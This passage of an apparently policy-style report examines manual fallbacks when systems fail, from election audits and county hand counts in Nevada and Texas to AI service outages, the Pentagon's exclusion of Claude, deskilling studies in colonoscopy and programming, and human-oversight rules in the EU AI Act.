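Some audits called risk-limiting cannot limit the risk of confirming a wrong result. To do that, an audit must go to a full hand count whenever the sample does not provide enough evidence for the reported result. An office that draws a fixed number of ballots, reports a good match and stops, however weak the evidence, has done a spot check. So has a county that audits its own share of a statewide race while other counties do nothing. An audit that finishes after the result is legally final cannot correct it.

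Pilots often have one of these features but can still be useful. Staff learn to build manifests and find particular ballots in storage, which is likely to go slowly the first time. However, it is a mistake to report such a pilot as confirming the winner.

Radcliffe writes that under Texas law a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered if necessary". If that means officials have a choice, the Texas audit has no definite risk limit, because the chance of correcting a wrong result would depend on their decision. The audited race, with its 12-point margin, was unlikely to require that decision. The audit covered no other contests, so it did not confirm the results of closer ones.

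After the 2020 election, partisan officials in Arizona and other states commissioned reviews of the results. The Movement Advancement Project argues that these should not be called audits, because unqualified people carried them out and compromised the ballots and machines. Opening ballot boxes without a proper chain of custody can make the paper ballots useless as evidence in any later check.

### Whether people believe the result

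MIT Election Lab's review of the research found that audits can increase voters' trust, especially when the process and results are open and easy to follow. But the activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit", and the former television correspondent Lara Logan called the Texas audit "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes.

At a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would check about 420 ballots on average, out of roughly 10 million. So small a sample can be enough because the strength of the evidence depends on how many ballots people draw at random, and hardly at all on the total number. Using dice to select the ballots stops officials from choosing convenient ones and has no influence on who wins.

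Logan also wanted an investigation of whether the people who voted were eligible. A risk-limiting audit cannot determine this, because the ballots in the box carry no names. Officials have to check eligibility earlier, through registration records and check-in, and an audit cannot refute a claim that those checks failed.

A person who will accept only a full hand count may be impossible to satisfy. But observers can use the seed and the manifest to work out which ballots officials should pull, and with BRAVO they can keep the running score themselves on paper. Oltmann's other demand, that Texas publish every chain-of-custody record for the ballots, is reasonable. Lindeman and Stark want officials to check that evidence before drawing the first ballot, and publishing it would let skeptics check it too.

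## Nye and Gillespie counties: counting every ballot by hand

Risk-limiting audits check a machine's count, but some officials and activists want people to count every ballot instead. A full hand count would be the most complete manual fallback for an election because it needs neither the scanners that Westchester still relied on for its count nor the company that programs them. Nye County, Nevada, tried a full hand count in 2022, and the Republican Party in Gillespie County, Texas, ran one in 2024. Both chose to do this and had months to prepare, so an office that had to switch on election night would probably do worse.

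### Nye County, 2022

Nye's commissioners called for hand counting in March 2022 at the request of Jim Marchant, the Republican candidate for Nevada secretary of state, according to The Nevada Independent. Marchant falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. One supporter of the plan told the Associated Press (2022) that a phone with a hotspot, left on a counter, could connect voting machines to the internet. In August the commissioners appointed Mark Kampf, an accountant, to run the county's elections.

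Kampf's teams began counting early ballots in late October. Associated Press reporters watched one group whose members had different totals for eight candidates after half an hour. Recounting took nearly 40 minutes, and two totals still differed, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Nevada officials begin unprecedented hand count of ballots*. The Independent Media Institute's *In Nevada County, a Harbinger of the Chaos* (2022) reports that the teams counted 50 ballots on the first day, a number so low that it may be for each team.

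The teams read candidates' names aloud, which let observers follow the count but also hear results while other people were still voting. The Nevada Supreme Court had already ordered the county to prevent that. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada complained that its observers could hear the results, the court clarified its order, and the secretary of state told the county to "cease hand counting immediately" until the polls closed on November 8. That account comes from the Brennan Center, which helped represent the challengers in a second case after the count resumed on November 10. The county then had eight days to finish and approve its results.

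A tabulator had already counted all the ballots, and its totals were official. In a court filing, Nye County (2022) defended its right to hold a hand count after the machine count. No election result depended on the hand count, so it is weak evidence that people could replace the tabulator.

Kampf later said that the hand count had been 99.89% accurate compared with the machines, and that most differences involved marks the scanners had missed, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nye clerk says hand count was more accurate than voting machines*. His explanation is plausible, because a scanner can ignore a barely filled oval that a person would notice. But he also called the hand count "really 100% accurate", which would be true only if someone had examined every disputed ballot and found the machine wrong each time. The 99.89% figure describes the finished count, so it doesn't show how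 often teams made mistakes on a first reading.

### Gillespie County, 2024

Gillespie Republicans hand-counted more than 8,000 ballots, each with more than 30 races, in their March 2024 primary, Fifield reported. The party trained 350 people, who recorded more than 2,300 hours of work on election day at $12 an hour, according to Votebeat's *Gillespie County's election worker costs more than double* (2024). They finished at about 4 a.m.

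Their wages came to more than $27,000. The county's voting equipment cost $160,968 and should last 15 years. Spread over those years, and with $9,120 a year for licenses and support and about $6,000 to program each election, the equipment costs about $26,000 in a year with one election and $32,000 in a year with two. The Texas Tribune puts the total cost of the hand count at more than $40,000, compared with about $7,000 for the machine-counted primary of 2020.

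In the following days, the party found wrong totals on the official forms from 12 of its 13 precincts. In Precinct 6, 197 people had voted, so the votes and blanks in each race should have added up to 197. Scott Netherland, who ran the precinct, had reported 160 in one race and 207 in another, and he found errors in seven races, according to Votebeat's *Texas county’s GOP officials declared hand count a success* (2024). Another precinct judge, exhausted after a long night, wrote 451 instead of 415. An hour after certifying the results, Bruce Campbell, the party's county chair, found one more mistake. None of the corrections changed a winner.

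Campbell defended the method by describing the teams. One person called out the votes, another checked the caller, and three people wrote down the tally. "Three of them are not going to make the same error," he said. Keeping three tallies protects well against a slip by one person, but all three write down what the caller says, so a misread ballot produces three matching mistakes unless the checker notices it. The errors the party described came mostly from a later step, when one tired person copied or added up the totals.

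Officials found these errors because the numbers did not add up. If a team had credited ten votes to the wrong candidate, the total for the race would still have been correct, just as Dallas County's wrong ballots would have passed a comparison of voters with ballots. Finding that kind of error takes a second count, which Gillespie did not hold. Texas requires a partial recount only when machines have counted the ballots, and the party chose not to do one voluntarily. The ballots could not go through a scanner either, so nobody can show that the count was accurate, though it may have been.

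### Error rates in experiments

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a hand count directly if they know the correct result beforehand. Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012), in *Post-Election Auditing*, had groups count two races on 120 ballots. About 47% of the groups got the total wrong for at least one of four candidates, and 40% got the number of valid ballots wrong. The average error in a candidate's total was 1.4%, or fewer than two votes in every 120.

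Error rates in hand counts varied by method, according to Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012). In the "read-and-mark" procedure, one person reads a vote aloud, a second checks it, and two others record it. Its error rate was between 0.5% and 1%. In "sort-and-stack", three people without separate jobs handle one race at a time, and the error rate was up to 2%. The Gillespie teams used something close to read-and-mark, the method with the lower error rate.

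These results probably overstate the errors of experienced staff with time to recount. Georgia's county workers came much closer to the machines' totals in their November 2026 audit, but they had those totals to compare with and fewer contests to read. The experiment more closely resembles a fallback that an office puts together in a hurry. Political scientists who compared Wisconsin's original results with its 2011 and 2016 recounts also found that scanners were more accurate than people on average. The comparison is imperfect because the Wisconsin places that count by hand tend to be small.

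### How many people a large county would need

Gillespie's 2,300 hours for 8,000 ballots work out to about 290 person-hours per thousand ballots. With 30 races on each ballot, that is about 35 seconds of work for each race on each ballot.

The experiment gives a similar figure. Groups took 14 minutes to count the second race on 120 ballots, or seven seconds a ballot. With three or four people in each group, that is 21 to 28 seconds of labor per ballot, excluding breaks and paperwork. A real count should take somewhat longer, as Gillespie's did.

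A county with 300,000 ballots and 40 contests on each would have to read 12 million choices. At Gillespie's pace, the count would take about 115,000 person-hours, or 383 for every thousand ballots. At the experiment's speed, it would still take between 70,000 and 93,000 person-hours. The table applies Gillespie's pace to counts of different sizes.

| Ballots | Contests counted | Person-hours | People needed to finish in one 12-hour day | People needed to finish in ten 8-hour days |
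|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 40 | 1,150 | 96 | 14 |
| 8,000 | 30 | 2,300 | 190 | 29 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 2,900 | 240 | 36 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 8,600 | 720 | 110 |
| 300,000 | 40 | 115,000 | 9,600 | 1,440 |

A full count in one day would need about one counter for every 31 voters, and $1.4 million in wages at Gillespie's rate. Gillespie had proportionally more counters in 2024, one for every 23 ballots, but it had months to recruit them and the support of a local campaign. The estimate of 115,000 hours is also probably too low, because it assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of ballots, and a large county has more ballot styles and far more tally sheets to add together.

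### The same work two years later

Campbell sent the precinct chairs contact details for all 355 people who had counted in 2024, but by January 2026 only about 60 had signed up for a job that needed closer to 200. The party voted 7–3 to let machines count the early ballots and kept the hand count for election day.

That left just under 3,000 ballots with more than 40 contested races. Workers made fewer errors, and one precinct chair credited redesigned tally sheets. The last precinct still did not deliver its results until 2:47 a.m., according to Votebeat's *Despite fewer ballots than in 2024* (2026). Its chair, Neill Northington, had finished counting at around midnight and spent the remaining time filling out the form and doing the arithmetic. Northington had been the first to propose hand counting in 2024, as a test of the county's machines. After the hand count made no meaningful difference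 to the outcomes, Northington considered the machines trustworthy and opposed counting by hand again.

The volunteers had wanted to prove a point and lost interest in about two years, so a county could not count on them in an emergency.

Eastland County Republicans also counted by hand that day, with 41 contests on the ballot. Shortly after midnight, workers in the town of Rising Star phoned the county's elections administrator, Temi Nichols, to say that some counters had quit and the others could not read the tally sheets they had left. State law did not allow the workers to pause the count and resume in the morning. Some asked Nichols to run the ballots through the machines, but switching would have required a court order and a new test of the machines, which had already passed one for the Democratic primary. The count ended at about 2 p.m. on Wednesday. Nichols then needed a judge's permission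 to open a sealed ballot box because a poll worker had locked the results form inside, according to Votebeat's *Eastland’s hand count of Republican primary ballots stretched into Wednesday* (2026).

In Calhoun County, about 100 people counted 3,153 Republican ballots. If those ballots were as long as Eastland's, Gillespie's pace would mean about 12 hours of work per person. The count took nearly 34 hours from start to finish, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *Hand count of Calhoun County Republican ballots takes nearly 34 hours*. It ended about two hours before the state's deadline, but the results did not reach the state until Friday, and officials confirmed that the party had missed the deadline, according to Votebeat's *Calhoun County Republicans miss state-mandated results deadline because of hand counting* (2026). As in Gillespie, the paperwork may have been a bigger problem than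 reading the ballots.

Gillespie had at least prepared machine counting as a fallback. Its elections administrator, Jim Riley, had the 2026 ballots designed so that a scanner could read them, because he "anticipated the collapse potential" of the hand count.

### Dallas County's abandoned plan

Dallas County Republicans wanted to set a national example in their March 2026 primary by using no electronic voting machines and counting every ballot by hand. Trump praised the plan, Talking Points Memo reported. The party dropped it on December 30, 2025, and its chair, Allen West, cited cost and logistics, according to Votebeat's *Dallas County Republicans abandon plan to hand-count ballots in March primary* (2025). The large number of races required more printing, tables and chairs, and the party could find only 1,300 to 1,500 counters, according to FOX 4's *Dallas County GOP drops plan to hand-count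 paper ballots*.

At Gillespie's pace, 1,500 people working 12 hours could count about 47,000 ballots with 40 contests each, enough for about 3% of the county's registered voters. West was right to give up the plan two months early, because the party could not easily have switched methods once counting had begun.

The party still made voters use their own precincts instead of countywide sites, which led to the late ballots that went uncounted. Eastland had made the same change because of its hand count. Workers at the Eastland courthouse redirected at least 89 voters, and a voter in Gorman who asked for an accessible machine learned that the site had none. The counting method therefore affected voters before counting began. Fifield reported that West agreed to bring back countywide sites for the May runoff, despite opposition within the party, and resigned in April.

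### Hand counting in November 2026

In the November 2026 election, it was mostly small towns that counted ballots by hand. In Maine, 88 towns did so, down from 161 in 2024, according to The Maine Monitor's *These Maine towns still count ballots by hand*. The 161 towns had an average of 248 registered voters. In Cranberry Isles, the town clerk and two volunteers had 48 ballots to count.

The debate continued in larger Shasta County, California, where voters in June backed a measure that would require hand counting, although it conflicts with state law, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Election Denier Likely Loses Job in Shasta County* (2026). A previous county clerk had estimated that hand-counting a presidential primary would take 375 extra staff and cost $658,925, according to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*. In November Shasta was the last county in the state to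 finish counting its in-person ballots. Sabalow's *Election denying California clerk slow to count ballots* (2026) describes staff shortages and a badly set up computer system, not a hand count.

### Why it works in Britain

Britain and Germany count their national elections by hand on election night, but their ballots are very short. A British voter picks one candidate for Parliament, and a German voter makes two choices. Staff can sort British ballots into one pile per candidate and count the piles, and observers can easily see whether a ballot is in the wrong one. With 40 contests on a ballot, staff would have to re-sort the whole stack for each contest or read every contest aloud from every sheet.

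American counties can do the same when they need only one result. At Gillespie's pace, Georgia's 2020 hand count of some 5 million presidential votes would have taken about 48,000 person-hours, or an average of 300 per county. Counting all 40 contests on those ballots would have taken 40 times as long.

### Transparency and independence from suppliers

Advocates have a point about transparency, because anyone can watch a person read a ballot but few people can check a scanner's software. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and rejected the voting computers the country had been using. Campbell told Votebeat that greater confidence was worth the extra cost. Asked whether residents felt more confident, Campbell could speak only for the 350 counters, who were mostly enthusiastic.

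Large counts are also harder to observe. Observers can easily follow three people counting 48 ballots, but in Gillespie in 2024 they would have had to watch teams in 13 precincts and a winery until 4 a.m., then officials adding up hundreds of totals over the following week. A hand-read random sample gives observers most of the same benefit in an afternoon.

A hand count also protects a county from problems with its suppliers. Decertifying a product, as Texas did with Dallas County's check-in software, could not have taken away Gillespie's counting method, and a missing update could not have stopped it. David Treibs, a precinct chair who opposes machine counting, argued that a shortage of workers would only make the count take longer. The ballots would still be there the next day, but workers may not stay to finish the count, as when counters in Rising Star went home. Hand counting also did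 not make Gillespie fully independent, because staff still had to type the 2024 results into the state's computer system, which took nearly three hours because they kept making new errors.

### Hand counts that filled a gap

Elmore County, Idaho, hand-counted all its ballots from the November 2025 election after finding discrepancies in the results. The count came to 3,193 ballots, including 373 that were missing from the election-night totals, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's *Elmore Hand Count Results Announced* (2025). Officials then ran the ballots through the same machines again and got the same totals as the hand count. Staff had processed some ballots on election night without saving the results, according to the office's *Elmore County Election Review Findings* (2025). The county had few enough ballots to count them all by hand, and officials could use that count to decide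 which totals to trust.

In March 2026, the first primary results in Newton County, Texas, were so inaccurate that the county clerk asked a judge for a recount. The electronic recount also failed. Eight days after the primary, the county still had no results and was considering a hand count, according to *Officials may have to have hand count votes* (Abrahams, 2026).

Even a very large county can hand-count a small part of its ballots. In July 2026, 22 three-person teams in Maricopa County, Arizona, checked about 5,200 early ballots, along with ballots from selected vote centers, in under five and a half hours (Arizona Secretary of State, 2026). More than 590,000 people had voted early, and the same 66 people could not have read all of those ballots before the results were due.

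Hand counting is therefore a sound fallback for a random sample or a few thousand ballots, but it would not work for every ballot in a large county with many contests. An office with 300,000 ballots could choose, before the election, the few contests that cannot wait and count only those by hand. Counting three contests would take about 110 people ten working days. The other 37 would have to wait for a working scanner.

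## AI systems in daily work: outages, withdrawn suppliers and lost skills

Gillespie County's Republicans found far fewer people willing to count ballots by hand a second time. Organizations that give work to AI may face a similar shortage when a system fails or when a company or government withdraws it, because the work returns to people who may not have done it for months or years.

### OpenAI's outage of June 2025

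On June 10, 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted its first notice of trouble at 6:36 a.m. UTC and announced full recovery at 10 p.m., more than 15 hours later (OpenAI, 2025). In London, the trouble lasted from about 7:30 a.m. to 11 p.m.

OpenAI later traced the failure to a scheduled daily update of the operating system on its servers. The update restarted the program that manages network connections, which conflicted with another OpenAI program on the same machines and disconnected the servers from the network. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, saw slow and incomplete page loads from outside that fit this account.

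Six hours after its first notice, OpenAI announced that it had found the cause, and the repair took more than nine hours after that. Engineers had to reinstall the system software on many servers, and the company acknowledged that it had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly.

Other companies' software reaches OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). During the outage, API availability fell to 75%. An AI agent often sends many requests to finish one task. If each request has a 75% chance of working, a task that needs ten requests will succeed only about 6% of the time. Resending each failed request once raises that to about 52%. The real failures probably came in clusters, so some customers may have noticed little while others lost nearly all access.

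One customer was Prepr, whose software includes AI features. Its notice about the disruption stayed open for almost 20 hours, according to the monitoring firm Pingoru's copy of the timeline, *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025). Prepr closed the notice at 8:24 the next morning, ten hours after OpenAI had recovered, perhaps because nobody updated it overnight. The notice mentions only the AI features, which suggests that customers could keep using the rest of the product.

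### Shorter failures in 2026

On the night of June 2, 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its programming agent, Codex, had errors for about two hours (OpenAI, 2026). Codex wrongly rejected requests with the error code that servers normally use when a customer has sent too many. A user who saw that code could reasonably have waited for their limit to reset instead of switching to another tool. Dallas County's poll workers similarly misread a frozen screen.

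The July 23 failure began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, when network maintenance went wrong at a company that supplies part of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to OpenAI (2026). Service first recovered at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic defenses against traffic floods then disrupted the network again, possibly because the rush of returning users looked like an attack. Everything was working by 2:26 p.m. An office that had moved its staff back to the AI at 11:16 would have needed its fallback twice that day, so offices also need a rule for when to return to the AI.

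Two days later, a faulty configuration update disrupted logins and other functions twice, first for 51 minutes and then for 34 (OpenAI, 2026).

A network fault also disrupted two of Anthropic's Claude models overnight on March 26–27, 2026, until engineers moved the work to healthy machines, according to a copy of the company's notice on Pingoru (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that a 22-minute fault on February 25 affected the public chatbot, the API and Claude for Government together. A government office with its own version of the service was therefore exposed to the same fault as everyone else. Similarly, a company that used ChatGPT and kept OpenAI's API in reserve could have lost both in June 2025 and again on July 23, 2026. A backup model from a second company protects against such common-cause failures only if that company does not rely on the same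 infrastructure supplier.

Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) had recorded 99 incidents from OpenAI's status page by late October. At least one incident was open during 54% of the hours in June 2026, but only 1% in August. These figures include incidents of any severity, so they greatly overstate how often the API was down.

### Effects on critical work

The effect of these outages on critical work is much harder to establish. An incident report counts failed requests but cannot show whether a customer was writing a poem or a hospital discharge letter. Customers who waited, switched to another company's model or did the work by hand would all look the same in OpenAI's figures.

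Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warned in 2025 that health professionals who get used to AI may do worse than they did before they started using it if it suddenly becomes unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. Her comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The risk is plausible, but she was describing something that could happen rather than an actual event.

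Election failures are easier to study than AI outages because they happen in public. Voters wait in line, reporters visit polling places, and lawyers submit officials' emails in court. When a company's AI system stops working, few outsiders see how its staff respond, so the lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Unlike an outage, a government decision can remove a supplier permanently. Texas did this to its counties in 2024 when it decertified the ExpressPoll check-in software, and the Pentagon did it to its own staff and contractors in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

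Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed. The government relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one.

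The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. A contractor can therefore keep Claude for its commercial customers but needs something else for its military contracts. It has to find every place where it uses Claude on those contracts, including inside products it buys from other companies. That search could take longer than choosing a replacement.

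In a social media post on February 27, 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and given the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's six months was longer than the roughly four months Texas counties had between the decertification and early voting. But a contractor that waited for the courts would have run out of time, because the appeals ruling came seven months after Trump's announcement and contradicted the California ruling.

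The replacement was another company's AI, which keeps the work automated but carries some of the same risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any company that hosts or updates a model has some influence over it, so moving to OpenAI changed which company had that influence. Military users could lose the new supplier in a similar dispute.

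On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

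Whoever is right about the law, users could not have foreseen the designation by testing Claude's output, because the model worked equally well before and after it.

### GPT-4o, removed and restored

A model's maker can also withdraw it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. People who had spent months learning which instructions GPT-4o followed well had to start again with a model that answered differently.

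Those users at least knew about the change, because the model's name disappeared from the menu. A company can also update a model without changing its name, and the model may then do worse at a particular job while the service appears normal. An office can look for this kind of silent failure by regularly running the system on real cases with known correct answers, much as counties test their scanners before an election.

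### Bainbridge's argument about practice

After an outage or a supplier's withdrawal, an organization may need people to do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants and other automated systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might struggle to do this.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the hardest ones to the operator. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, but skills fade without use, and the operator no longer practises them daily. Watching the machine does not replace that practice, because people are poor at staying alert for long when almost nothing happens.

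Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to take over in a crisis needs more skill than before automation, and that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because people step in so rarely. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants were relying on workers who had learned the job by hand, which later workers would not have done. Similarly, if an office introduces AI now, its experienced staff could take over if it failed this year, but their successors might not be able to.

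### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Researchers in Poland tried to measure this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Four clinics there introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors did some examinations with it and others without.

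Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced it. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

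Marcin Romańczyk suggested to Michigan Public (2025) that doctors without the AI were "subconsciously waiting for the green box" that normally marks a growth. Another experiment, which Johan Hulleman helped lead, supports this explanation, because people without expert training did worse at reading mammograms when they knew they could get AI help by pressing a button.

The Polish study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall, most obviously the clinics' caseload. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mostly because Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The study had no data on how long doctors spent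 looking, which might have settled the question.

The results with the AI switched on also suggest that something else had changed. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. An earlier randomized trial found that the device raised detection by about 20%, which implies an expected rate of about 34%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Overreliance might also have affected doctors while the AI was on, but the effect would have to be large to cancel out the device's benefit.

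A few doctors also accounted for much of the fall. The five women among the 19 went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen two points, to about 26.4%, instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that clinics that begin with unusually high rates tend to drift back toward the average.

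*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly and that the detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous ones, hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, rates the apparent loss of skill as a signal that needs testing, because it rests on one study whose design is open to other explanations.

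Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Doctors who have lost a skill need retraining, but those who have stopped looking as carefully may only need a reminder that the AI is off. Either way, patients would be worse off on the day of an outage.

### A trial in Norway

A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

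The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was gone. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after the AI was gone was about the same as before they used it.

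The trial is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill among the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI had also not improved their results, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

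Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could explain both results. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect is a habit of waiting for the AI's box, it could disappear once doctors know that no box will appear. That is encouraging for an organization that loses its AI permanently, but less so for one that loses it without warning for an afternoon.

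### Losing AI in the middle of a task

Laboratory studies come closer to that sudden loss. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some people solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot available, then lost it without warning for three more. On those three, people who had used the AI solved 57%, against 74% for people who had never had it, and skipped more problems. The exclusion rules probably inflated this gap, because they removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%.

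In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people rather than the method. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance similarly depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

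Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need most when they have to check an AI's work. The assistant did not make the group significantly faster. Some participants, however, preserved their learning by asking the assistant for explanations or making sure they understood the code it gave them. The three ways of working that preserved learning averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while the other three averaged 24% to 39%.

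These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study because they are randomized. But they lasted minutes, and participants did new or unimportant tasks. They support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of workers better than the claim that experts forget what they know. A direct test of that claim would take people who had done a job for years, let AI do it for a year or more, and then measure how well they did it without AI.

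### When the AI is running but wrong

People can also fail as a safeguard while the AI is still running. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so these figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

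In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. They caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. The lack of a mark seems to have reassured them.

Both results count against a common plan for handling silent failures, in which a person approves each decision after seeing the AI's answer. This is a weaker check than having the person reach a conclusion first and then compare it with the AI's.

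### Software inside election offices

Some election office staff have begun using chatbots to draft letters or training material. An outage causes little disruption because staff can write the letters themselves. A person who knows the rules can also correct mistakes in a draft before sending it.

Matching programs compare voter lists with other records to find people who have died, have moved or may not be citizens. These programs are often ordinary database searches, not AI, but they also depend on people to review the results. In October 2025 Texas announced that a federal citizenship database had flagged 2,724 possible noncitizens among the state's more than 18 million registered voters. Travis County then found that about a quarter of the people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship. If staff had removed everyone on the list without checking, those citizens would have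 lost their registrations, and many might have learned of it only at check-in.

A failure in signature checking would be the most like those at the polls. Software compares the signature on a mail ballot envelope with those on file and scores the match. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, a machine accepted about 30% of signatures in 2020 and people checked the rest. Donald Trump's campaign and the state's Republicans sued to stop the county from using the software, but a judge refused. California lets counties use such software to accept a signature, but not to reject one. If the software finds no match, an official must check the signature, and the county can reject the ballot only if two more officials each find beyond a reasonable doubt that the signatures differ.

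The more signatures the software accepts, the harder an outage would be for staff. If it accepts 30%, as in Clark County, staff already check the other 70%, and an outage adds about 43% to their work. If it accepts 80%, an outage gives them five times as much work. They would also be less prepared, because they would have checked only the doubtful signatures and had little practice with ordinary ones.

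Rules like California's protect voters from software that rejects too many signatures, but they don't help staff detect software that accepts too many. Staff have no reason to recheck an envelope the software has accepted, and once they separate the ballot from it, they cannot withdraw the vote. Before separating the ballots, an office could draw a random sample of accepted envelopes and have people judge the signatures without knowing what the software decided. This would measure the software's error rate and give staff regular practice at the job they would have to take over if it failed.

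## What the rules require of AI systems, and a fallback plan worked through

Pennsylvania law requires counties to supply enough emergency ballots to keep people voting when machines fail. Few AI rules require a comparable fallback. Most require a way to stop a system that goes wrong, but leave the organization to work out who will do the system's job afterward.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who can receive benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can spot faults, decide not to use the system, and override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state,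 using a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

A ballot scanner with an off switch might satisfy that last requirement. But the article requires nothing like Westchester's orange bags, which kept the voting going. A safe state is also easier to define for a machine than for an office. A robot arm that stops moving is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a benefits system that stops leaves people without money.

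To override a decision, an overseer has to know what the right decision would have been. Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in police, migration, border or asylum work. An organization that follows this rule has to keep staff who can compare faces. They would still rely on the AI to find possible matches, so they could not do the work without it during an outage.

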